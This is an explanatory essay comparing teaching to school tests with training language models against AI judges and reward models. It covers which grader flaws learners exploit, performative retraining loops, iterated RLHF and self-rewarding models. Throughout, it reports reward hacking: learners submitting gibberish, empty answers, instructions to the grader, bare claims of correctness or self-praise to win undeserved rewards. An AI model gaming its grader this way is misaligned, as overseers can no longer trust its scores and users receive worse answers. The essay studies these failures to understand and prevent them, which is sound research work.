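If the model has an even chance of passing a prompt, all 16 answers in a group get the same grade about once in 33,000 groups. This happens in 44% of groups if the model passes 95% or 5% of the time, and in 85% if it passes 99% or 1% of the time. Training therefore skips many of the prompts that the model almost always passes or almost always fails, much as the teacher in the press quotation was told to skip pupils who were almost certain to pass or fail.

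The resemblance to schools weakens for hard prompts. The algorithm that Yang and colleagues used divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If eight of 16 answers pass, each passing answer gets a push of 1. If only one passes, it gets a push of about 3.9. A rare success on a hard prompt therefore has a large effect, whereas a school gains nothing when a pupil far below the pass mark has a good day.

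Training that skips some prompts is more like a tutor picking exercises of the right difficulty than a teacher ignoring some pupils. An ignored pupil loses a year, but practice on one prompt can make the model better at others, including some it used to fail every time. Skipping prompts becomes a problem if they need a skill that the others don't, for example if the model fails in the same way on every essay that has to use sources.

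Rubrics make exact ties rarer because many totals are possible. But in Yang and colleagues' medical training run, the training judge's average score late in training was 98% of the maximum, so in many groups every answer probably got full marks. The remaining updates would then have come from small differences in score, which dividing by the standard deviation magnifies, and some of those differences may have come from inconsistent scoring by the judge. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives extra weight to the criteria on which answers differ most. It scored 27.0% with the stronger judge, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, but each method was run only once, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

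When a model's samples become less varied, their scores tie more often. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to keep samples varied, explains that once they converge, the feedback comes from repeated versions of one solution and improvement stalls. For example, a model that used to pass a prompt half the time but now gives the same wrong answer every time will learn nothing more from that prompt.

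### When narrowing is wanted

Some breadth is worth losing. If pupils can't read, moving an hour from social studies to reading may be the right decision. When a class stops inventing facts, its essays also become less varied, but the lost variety isn't worth restoring.

Karouzos and colleagues examined whether the lost variety consisted of wrong answers or valid alternatives, using six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the fall in variety among all answers and then among correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the fall remained among correct answers, so nearly all the lost variety had been mistakes. The share that remained was 38% on another programming test, 57 to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, where most of the lost variety had been acceptable answers.

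Losing correct alternatives hardly matters to someone who wants a single answer, but it matters more to someone who samples 16 answers and takes the most common one. On the school mathematics problems, this method raised the original model's score by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think had much less room to improve. On questions about popular misconceptions, it lowered every model's score because the most common answer tended to be the misconception.

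No program can sort essays in this way. Someone has to decide whether an unusual essay is mistaken or merely unusual, and a grader that favours typical text is badly suited to this. Opinions are even harder to sort. On a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety, and Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures can't identify which perspectives disappeared. The figure would be the same whether the model had stopped repeating a false claim or stopped presenting a reasonable minority view.

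## Which weaknesses of a grader learners exploit

Every grader has flaws, but learners exploit only some of them. The essay grader might overrate quotations, pass a blank page and mark down semicolons, yet after months of training the model's essays might show only the extra quotations. Work on school tests and work on AI judges both suggest that learners exploit a flaw if they can come across it and if using it then scores higher than a real attempt at the task.

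### Questions that repeat

Many school tests sample a subject thinly and in much the same way every year. According to Koretz, New York's eighth-grade mathematics test covered only 58% of the state's standards, the official statements of what pupils should know, over three years. The Massachusetts test for the same grade covered 90%.

Even when a test covered a standard, its questions on that standard could be very similar. One New York standard asked eighth-graders to apply percentages to taxes, price changes, interest, commission and tips. The state set 12 questions on it in five years, and 11 of them took one of two forms. In the first, pupils multiplied an amount by a percentage. In the second, they also had to add the result to the original amount or subtract it. The remaining question asked for a percentage change. A teacher could coach pupils to tell the two forms apart by words such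 as "total" and "new", and they could then answer those 11 questions mechanically.

Another standard asked pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation. Four of the five questions on it showed four numbers and asked which was largest. Koretz's recipe for these is to choose the number with the largest exponent and, if two tie, the one with the larger number in front. Given 3.2 × 10⁵, 8.1 × 10⁴, 4.7 × 10⁵ and 9.9 × 10³, a pupil can use it to find the right answer, 4.7 × 10⁵, without knowing what an exponent is. Like the memorised Pythagorean triples in the test-preparation book, the recipe gives right answers but doesn't help with a slightly different question, such as how many times larger one number is than another.

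New York's teachers could easily notice the repetition because the state published its questions after a single use. Test makers have reasons to keep questions similar. Adapting an old question costs less than writing a new one, and unfamiliar questions bring complaints from parents and teachers. Similar questions also reduce random error and make results easier to compare from year to year, but they make the test easier to coach for.

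The evidence that teachers exploit predictable tests is indirect. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) found that pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up more of the state test in earlier years. Teachers may have shifted their lessons toward those standards, or they may always have emphasized them. Koretz cites the study as showing larger gains on such questions. Larger gains are better evidence, because a long-standing emphasis would explain high scores more easily than rising ones.

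### Errors a learner can trigger

With an AI judge, too, a learner can exploit only some of the mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira et al., 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. A judge that makes random errors is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, so training can make the learner produce that feature more often.

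Random errors do less harm than one might expect. Suppose a judge accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *g* of right ones, and pays 1 for each answer it accepts. A right answer then earns 1 − *g* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so the advantage of being right is

$$J = 1 - f - g$$

If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. The difference, *J*, is 0.7 instead of the 1 that a perfect judge would give, so the learner should still improve, but more slowly. If *J* falls to zero, right and wrong answers earn the same average reward, and the learner has nothing to learn from it.

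*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one experiment it describes, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. But a model of similar size from another family collapsed when they reversed 30%.

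Systematic errors can be far worse. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any answer containing a particular keyword, accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The learner ignored a third trigger, which worked only half the time. The damage depended on the product of how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the model used it before training.

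### Which flaw a model finds first

Those triggers were artificial, and real judges have many flaws at once. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) further trained a small language model that could already judge mathematical answers. Of the correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the model then recognised 62%, up from 49%. It accepted many worthless answers, such as meaningless text, both before and after this training.

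Each version then served, alongside the rule-based checker, as the judge for a learner with 7 billion parameters. Only the improved version failed. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the same answers fell, because the learner had begun to submit single characters and gibberish. With the original, less accurate judge, the learner didn't do this and reached a higher peak score on mathematics tests, 57.3% against 55.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their learner wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge's flaws.

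Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more specific explanation. Training can reinforce a worthless kind of answer only if the learner happens to write it and the judge happens to accept it. They call the product of these two rates the exposure of the flaw. Multiplied by the number of answers in each training step, *N*, it gives the number of undeserved rewards to expect per step:

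$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

*p* is the share of the starting model's answers that show the pattern, and *f* is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The training used 256 answers per step.

Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They studied 14 patterns, among them empty answers, instructions to the grader and bare claims to be correct. The original model produced these patterns only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, so they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the starting model so that a pattern's frequency was unrelated to how easily it fooled the judges.

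The learner exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have predicted that pattern in only 6 of the 12 runs, and the learner's starting habits alone in 2.

These 12 runs shared three starting models, so they are not 12 independent successes. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more, each with its own starting model and only two planted patterns, and recorded their predictions in advance. They chose each pair of patterns so that exposure would conflict with either the error rate or the model's habits. The table shows one of these runs.

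| Pattern | Share of the starting model's answers | Judge's error rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be right because of its expertise | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Claims to be right but never does the working | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

Claims without working fool the judge more reliably, but the learner appeals to its expertise more than three times as often, so appeals to expertise bring in over twice as many rewards at the start. The learner exploited this pattern first, at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a range of 44 to 153. Exposure correctly predicted the pattern in all six runs, and the exploitation began within the predicted range each time.

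The timing fits the idea that a habit needs a certain number of rewards before it takes off. In the main runs, the step at which exploitation first began was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure about halved the wait. No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took off in those runs, though some might have with longer training.

Exposure doesn't predict what happens next. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the run in the table with a new starting model, the appeal to expertise again came first, at step 50, but the claim without working appeared at step 70 and eventually replaced it. In the original run, the claim without working had died out. An answer has to beat its group's average to be reinforced, so once nearly every answer in a group uses the same trick, only a trick that works more often can spread. The grader's error rates therefore matter more later in training,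 as long as the learner still tries the alternatives.

Blocking one flaw can also lead the learner to exploit another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern the learner had exploited first. The rule delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other before the learner exploited a different pattern.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the habits were planted. Without planting, the learner exploited nothing within 300 steps, so the runs show which of several available habits comes to dominate, but not how a model acquires them. Huang and colleagues found that models can acquire such habits without planting. Chance also plays a part. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. And a more capable model might work out what a judge would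 accept instead of stumbling on it. A count of its starting habits would then be a poor guide to which weaknesses it exploits.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues built a hard set from problems that the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set from problems that it solved five to seven times. They then compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the learner exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy set, and no pair showed the reverse.

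The reason is that a rare success gets a large push, as with Chicago-style borderline prompts. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers in a group, the push for each accepted answer is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard problems, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers early in training, which gives each accepted answer a push of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, for a push of 0.7. A trick that fools the judge therefore pushes the learner more than two and a half times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

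A trick also has to succeed more often than ordinary answers to benefit the learner. The appeal to expertise in the table succeeded 61% of the time, while the same judge accepted only 21 to 22% of the starting model's answers on the hard problems. On easy problems, an ordinary attempt would have succeeded about as often as the trick, so the learner would have gained nothing from it. This also explains the only wrong prediction in four runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern. The pattern they expected to win had a high exposure but never spread, because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, against 26% for the model's answers in general.

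If this holds more widely, a company that gives its model harder prompts as the model improves also keeps giving it an incentive to exploit the judge. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources. But the gap in acceptance rates remained when Lyu and colleagues compared only problems from a single source.

### Biases planted in a judge

In the experiments described so far, the learner used a trick instead of answering. More often, a judge grades a real answer but gives extra credit for something irrelevant, as when the essay grader overrates quotations. Wang and colleagues studied this kind of flaw by building it into the judge. One copy of a language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and another checked for a single irrelevant feature. If the second copy found the feature, the learner received an extra 0.5.

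One experiment tested four features: certain words, warm closing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. Each of its eight runs trained a model with 4 billion parameters using one feature, on either instruction-following tasks or medical questions.

Wang and colleagues describe each bias by its discoverability, or how soon the learner begins to exploit it, and its exploitability, or how fast the behavior then spreads. They set the onset at the step where the reward had clearly diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of cut-offs and used the most frequent result.

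To explain the differences in onset, they looked at the first 60 steps and asked whether the feature went along with good answers. Their measure is an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature in good answers}}{\text{odds of the feature in poor answers}}$$

If 10% of good essays and 20% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, and the odds ratio is 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean self-praise is equally common in both groups.

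| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the learner was quicker to exploit features with higher ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation. Training on the rubric score reinforces the features that good answers share, so these become more frequent even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appeared mainly in poor answers, so the rubric score held it back.

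But six runs is a small sample, and the odds ratio is less reliable than it looks in the table. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs, the layout bias on instructions and the word bias on medical questions, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonuses the layout bias had the higher ratio, 0.88 against 0.79 and 0.95 against 0.87, yet the learner took about 180 to 190 steps longer to exploit it, although they say that the pattern held throughout. The different tasks may explain the reversal, but the ratio still seems better for comparing biases within one task than for predicting when exploitation will begin.

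The learner never exploited the bias in two of the eight runs, the one that rewarded warm closings on instruction-following tasks and the one that rewarded the fixed layout on medical questions. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare in those settings for the learner to find in time, but they didn't test this with longer training. The exposure account would predict the same result. The bonus was the same for every feature, so much of the difference between runs had to come from how often the learner produced the feature and how much the feature lowered the rubric score. The odds ratio captures only the effect on rubric score, since a feature can be very rare and still have a ratio of 1.

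Learners seem to exploit a grader's preference for a feature less readily when the feature is harder to produce. When asked directly, the untrained model produced the fixed layout in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. The layout also spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. A larger bonus made the layout start spreading earlier but barely changed how fast it spread.

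A bias that learners find late can be as harmful as one they find early. Self-praise was the last to appear in both tasks and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the model trained to praise itself scored 36.1. The problem was not visible in the first 400 steps.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

People usually choose a grader by its accuracy, the share of answers or pairs it judges correctly in a fixed sample. The two judges from the puzzle show that a more accurate grader can still be exploited more often. Lyu and colleagues tested both judges in their own experiment, with the same three starting models and hard problems. On ordinary answers from the learner, the improved judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. The learner exploited the improved judge in all three runs and the original in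 one. One kind of empty answer fooled the improved judge on 63% of problems and the original on 13%.

An accuracy test can miss such a flaw because the answers that trigger it are rare. Before any were planted, answers matching the 14 patterns made up about one in 9,000 in total, so a judge that accepted all of them would lose about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Training then makes those answers common, and the sample the engineer used to choose the judge no longer resembles the answers it has to grade. Gupta and Joshi mention a judge that worked without reference answers and correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

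A grader can also be accurate and free of exploitable flaws but still train a learner slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the learner is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. For example, if an essay grader scored every essay the learner tends to write between 0.50 and 0.52, the learner would improve very slowly.

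Razin and colleagues treated one reward model as the truth and compressed its scores without changing their order. The compressed version ranked every pair correctly, but a language model trained on it improved more slowly than models trained on ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the learner's own outputs correctly. The ordinary reward models' advantage may not last, because longer training on an imperfect reward model can lead to overoptimisation, and Razin and colleagues note that more accurate models are usually harder to exploit.

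When Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models, they also found that no single reward model gave the best results for every language model. A published ranking of graders can't reflect this, because it gives each grader the same place regardless of which model it will train. Lyu and colleagues' exposure score does take the learner into account, but an engineer has to measure it again for each new learner by sampling a few thousand of that learner's answers before training begins.

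## Graders that change along with their learners

An exposure score goes out of date when the learner changes, and also when someone retrains the grader. Retraining is an obvious response to drift. If pupils have learned to please last year's essay grader, the district can fit a new one to this year's essays. Whether that helps depends mostly on where the new training data come from, so it is worth separating four cases:

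- A grader can stay fixed, as the reward models of Gao and colleagues did when they produced overoptimisation.
- A grader can learn from fresh outside judgements, for instance if expert readers mark a sample of each year's essays.
- A grader can learn from its own verdicts or from whatever its learners now produce, with nobody outside the loop checking either.
- A grader's own objective can reward it for changing its learners. A tutoring program that earns its score by predicting pupils' marks is an example, because it can influence the marks.

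### A loop that settles in the wrong place

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, an essay grader influences the essays it grades once pupils write to suit it.

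Let θ stand for the grader's parameters, *D*(θ) for the work that learners produce under that grader, and ℓ for the grader's loss on one piece of work. The performative risk is the average loss on the work that the grader itself brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\; \ell(z;\theta)$$

The parameters appear twice because they affect both the work and how well the grader fits it. A performatively optimal grader has the lowest possible performative risk. A performatively stable grader only has to be the best fit to the work that it has already brought about:

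$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\; \ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining leaves a stable grader as it was, so an engineer might take stability for a sign that the grader is now right.

A small example shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose good essays contain one quotation on average, and the grader has a setting for how many quotations it treats as normal. Pupils respond to the setting, and their average becomes 1 plus half the setting. Every year the district refits the grader so that the setting equals the pupils' latest average. The setting starts at 1, which is the target.

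| Year | Grader's setting | Pupils' average | Disagreement | Pupils' distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The grader and the pupils both settle at 2 quotations, twice as many as good writing needs. The disagreement column falls while the other error column rises, so a district that tracked only disagreement would think it was making steady progress.

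When the strength of the pupils' response, *f*, is below 1, the setting levels off at 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2 when *f* is 0.5 and 10 when *f* is 0.9. When *f* is 1, the setting rises by one every year without end. When *f* is 1.5, it goes from 1 to 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1, and keeps accelerating.

Perdomo's general result has the same shape. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

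Here ε limits how far the learners' work can shift for each unit of change in the grader. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the grader or the work changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error in the example, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. With ε at 0.5, the distance halves every year.

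When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In a classroom version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a grader predicts the share of pupils who will open with a quotation. If it predicts half or more, every pupil avoids doing so, and otherwise every pupil does it. With retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a grader's stability and optimality do not in general imply each other. Perdomo's paper proves that stable and optimal graders are close if learners respond weakly and the loss function is sharply curved. Without such assumptions the gap can be large, which is why Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, propose minimising the performative risk directly instead of retraining until the grader stops changing.

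That wouldn't help in the quotation example, where the optimal setting is also 2. The loss compares the grader with the pupils and doesn't include the target of one quotation. Even holding the setting at 1 would leave the pupils at 1.5, because they respond to the grader as well as to their lessons. To get one quotation per essay, the district would have to set the grader to 0, even though the target is one.

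The theory also assumes that the same grader always produces the same behaviour, but behaviour can depend on earlier graders too. Pupils remember what last year's grader rewarded, and a language model trained against one grader usually keeps habits from that training when it is trained against the next. The results in the original paper come from a simulation with real credit records but invented responses from the applicants, so they are weak evidence of how strongly real people or models respond.

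### Fresh judgements from outside

Outside judgements weaken the loop. If expert readers who want one quotation supply a share *s* of the data for each refit, the effective response falls from *f* to *f*(1 − *s*). When *f* is 1.5, the loop stops running away once the readers supply more than a third of the data. When *f* is 0.5 and readers supply half the data, the setting ends at 1.33 instead of 2.

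With language models, the usual way to do this is to collect new comparisons on the latest model's answers, train a new reward model on them, and train the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a larger "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judges. In each round, the learner, a very small language model with 410 million parameters, answered 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better of two answers to each. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these picks, and the learner trained against it for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran most settings eight times with different random seeds, which is unusually thorough for this kind of work.

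The gap between the two models' scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the learner had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive over the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth under all settings. Some of this overoptimisation was not visible in the average scores. Far from the starting point, the distributions of the two models' scores diverged again in every round.

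Wolf and colleagues tested three design choices, including how to use the old comparisons, which mattered a good deal. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Part of that advantage probably came from having more data, since the pooled data were four times as large by the fourth round. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first one did with the same amount of data, so fresh answers seem to help too.

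The learner's starting point mattered at least as much. Restarting from the original model in every round, which isn't possible with human pupils, was the most reliable choice. A learner that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with a new grader. A compromise that blended the old and new parameters improved steadily but couldn't rescue the runs that had gone most wrong. This fits the worry about memory, because a restarted learner responds only to the current grader, as the theory of performative prediction assumes, while a continued one also keeps habits it learned under earlier graders.

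The remaining choice was whether to combine old and new reward models by averaging their scores or parameters. This made little difference with the smallest reward models, but with larger ones (160 million parameters), some combinations came close to the results from pooled data.

#### Making expert feedback go further

New judgements are expensive, particularly when only a few people are qualified to give them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to learn more from each one. Their expert gave each answer a score and a detailed written assessment. A weaker grader, built from the same model as the learner, then learned from the assessments and supplied the rewards. In one set of experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments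 and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed them.

They measured success by the share of the gap that each method closed between the untrained learner's score and the score of a learner trained directly on the expert's marks. That direct training took on the order of 100,000 assessments.

| Grader | Stories: share of gap closed | Plans: share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
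| New rubrics written from expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the written feedback, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the written feedback, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Changing the grader's instructions helped with stories but not with plans, where the unaided grader was already better. For stories, almost all the benefit came from the first version of the rubrics. After the learner trained against one rubric, a new rubric no longer brought the grader as close to the expert as it had been at the start. Changing the grader's parameters worked far better than changing its instructions.

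The written assessments mattered more than the scores. When the grader learned only to predict the expert's scores, each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the learner was overoptimising again within 200 training steps. A grader that learned from the written assessments resisted overoptimisation for much longer. It did about as well when it was given the assessments without the scores. This is useful because people often find it easier to say what is wrong with an essay than to give it a mark out of 100.

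These results are encouraging, but the expert was a language model, and each method ran only once or twice. The same expert supplied both the feedback and the final marks, so those marks aren't an audit measure. The top of the gap is also somewhat arbitrary, because training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the outputs collapse into near-copies, and Ye and Benton decided by hand where to stop. Even the rubric method that used the fewest expert assessments needed about 3,000 assessments of stories, which is a lot of reading for a human expert.

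#### When the retrained grader fails too

Retraining a grader on known faults may only replace those faults with others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The model's reward rose throughout training, but its score on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell. It also developed habits such as opening about 60% of its replies with "Okay".

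A second language model had listed 20 such habits during a related run. Baldo and colleagues used the list to create about 15,000 new comparisons, each between a good reply with none of the habits and a reply with at least one, and added these to the original 30,000. They then trained a new reward model and a new learner. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits that emerged were new. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test set, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so the problem again did not show up in test accuracy.

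The result resembles what Lyu and colleagues saw when they blocked one flaw and the learner moved to another. But no psychologist labelled the new comparisons, so this isn't a clean test of outside judgement. An AI judge decided which replies had the habits, and the old reward model decided which replies were good, so the new model learned to overrate whatever else the old one overrated. Four rounds of labels from the gold model worked better in Wolf's experiment, perhaps because those labels covered everything that affected the gold model's scores, not just a list of known faults.

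### Models that grade themselves

The most readily available source of new judgements is the model being trained. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B both write answers and mark them. It first learned from a small set of human-written answers and from 1,630 examples of marking, filtered so that the marks agreed with human rankings. Then it wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored each out of 5 against a short rubric, and trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The improved model wrote and marked the next batch.

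| | Agreement with human rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

The model became slightly better at judging even though it received no further examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. This appears to be the opposite of the quotation loop, in which repeated refitting moves both sides away from the target.

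The answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which decided the wins, may favour long answers, as many judges do. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts showed the same trend, but people like long answers too. The agreement figures come from ranked answers that people had written, so they don't show whether the model could still judge its own later answers, which were longer and may have had new faults. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, so the training seems to have helped the model use what it already knew. The training also ran for only two rounds, and Wolf's learners improved most in the early rounds too, so the gains may not continue.

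Later work tried to train the judge as well. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also compared pairs of its own verdicts and learned from the ones it preferred. To control length, the method chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner in each pair. Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its answers stayed about as long as before. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so much of the gain didn't depend on the model judging its own verdicts. However, the judge's average score drifted from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the judge's improvement slowed in later rounds, probably because the model's answers had become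 unlike the human-written ones.

#### Rewarding agreement

Mathematics problems allow an even simpler kind of self-grading. The model answers a problem many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found early gains comparable to those from training on the true answers. With longer training, though, the model optimised consistency instead of correctness, and its performance risked collapse.

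Both results follow from the reward. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 35% of the time. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more common until the right answer disappears. On problems where the right answer is the most common, the same process makes the model more reliable. The early gains come from these problems and stop when the model gives the same answer every time.

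Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how much pressure towards variety would stop this. In their simplest model, an answer earns the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an extra term of strength *c* pulls all *n* possible answers towards equal shares. If one answer starts with a share *M* below a half and the others are equal, the model avoids settling on the leader only if

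$$c > \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

With ten possible answers, that means a strength of 0.18 when the leader has 20% of the answers and 0.27 when it has 40%. Prevention therefore needs the least strength early on. But a term that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can preserve the right answer but can't move it into the lead. When Hwang and Hwang rewarded rare answers on a set of 500 competition problems, the learner more often had at least one right answer among 32 attempts, but a single attempt was right less often. Picking out the right answer still takes information from outside the loop.

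#### Does it matter that the grader is the learner?

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran a more direct comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with a reward that depended on the probability a judge assigned to "Yes" as the reply to "Is the answer correct?" The judge was either the learner itself, which changed with every update, or a copy frozen at the start of training. The two versions gave almost the same results. With the changing judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of a run that used the true answers.

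When they trained for much longer with the changing judge, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The learner had begun to repeat its final answer and to pad its reasoning with empty assurances that the answer must be correct. Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, but giving the judge the true answer on just 1% of problems largely prevented it. The quotation loop is a poor model of this case, because in that loop so little outside data would have almost no effect. Even rare checks may stop a trick from increasing the learner's overall reward if the penalty is large enough.

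*Co-rewarding* (2025), by contrast, attributes collapse to rewards that come from the current learner, and reports steadier training when the reward comes from elsewhere. The two findings may be compatible. Rentschler and Roberts saw little difference between changing and frozen judges, but over a fairly short run. Two of their other frozen judges also led to declining accuracy, so freezing the judge removes at most one cause of decline.

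A model can collapse in training even when its grader is correct. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin in which a coding model was trained on a reward that correctly verified its programs. The model's success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. When a self-grading model collapses, it is therefore worth rerunning the training with correct rewards before blaming the grader.

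### Preference for text like one's own

A model that marks its own work may also favour text that resembles its own, a bias known as self-preference. If this bias added the same bonus to everything the model wrote, it would do no harm in self-rewarding training, because every candidate answer would get the bonus. The bonus would matter if the judge compared that model with another, or marked pupils' essays, some of them written with the judge's help.

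Self-grading is harmful when a model prefers whichever of its own answers is most typical. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes this preference by defining the reward for an answer as its log-probability under the current model, so likelier text always scores higher. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker preference for typical text in human raters, and their formula for its effect on training applies here too.

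What self-grading adds is that the preference feeds on itself. Take the three equally good essay openings with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose that in each round the model trains on this reward, with a KL penalty of weight 1 that holds it near the previous round's model. Each round then squares the shares and rescales them to add up to 100%:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^2$$

The most common opening's share rises from 50% to 66%, 87% and 98% over three rounds. If the grader had stayed fixed at the original model's probabilities, the share would have risen to 66%, 78% and 87%. With the changing grader, it reaches 87% in two rounds instead of three, and the lead over the fixed grader grows after that.

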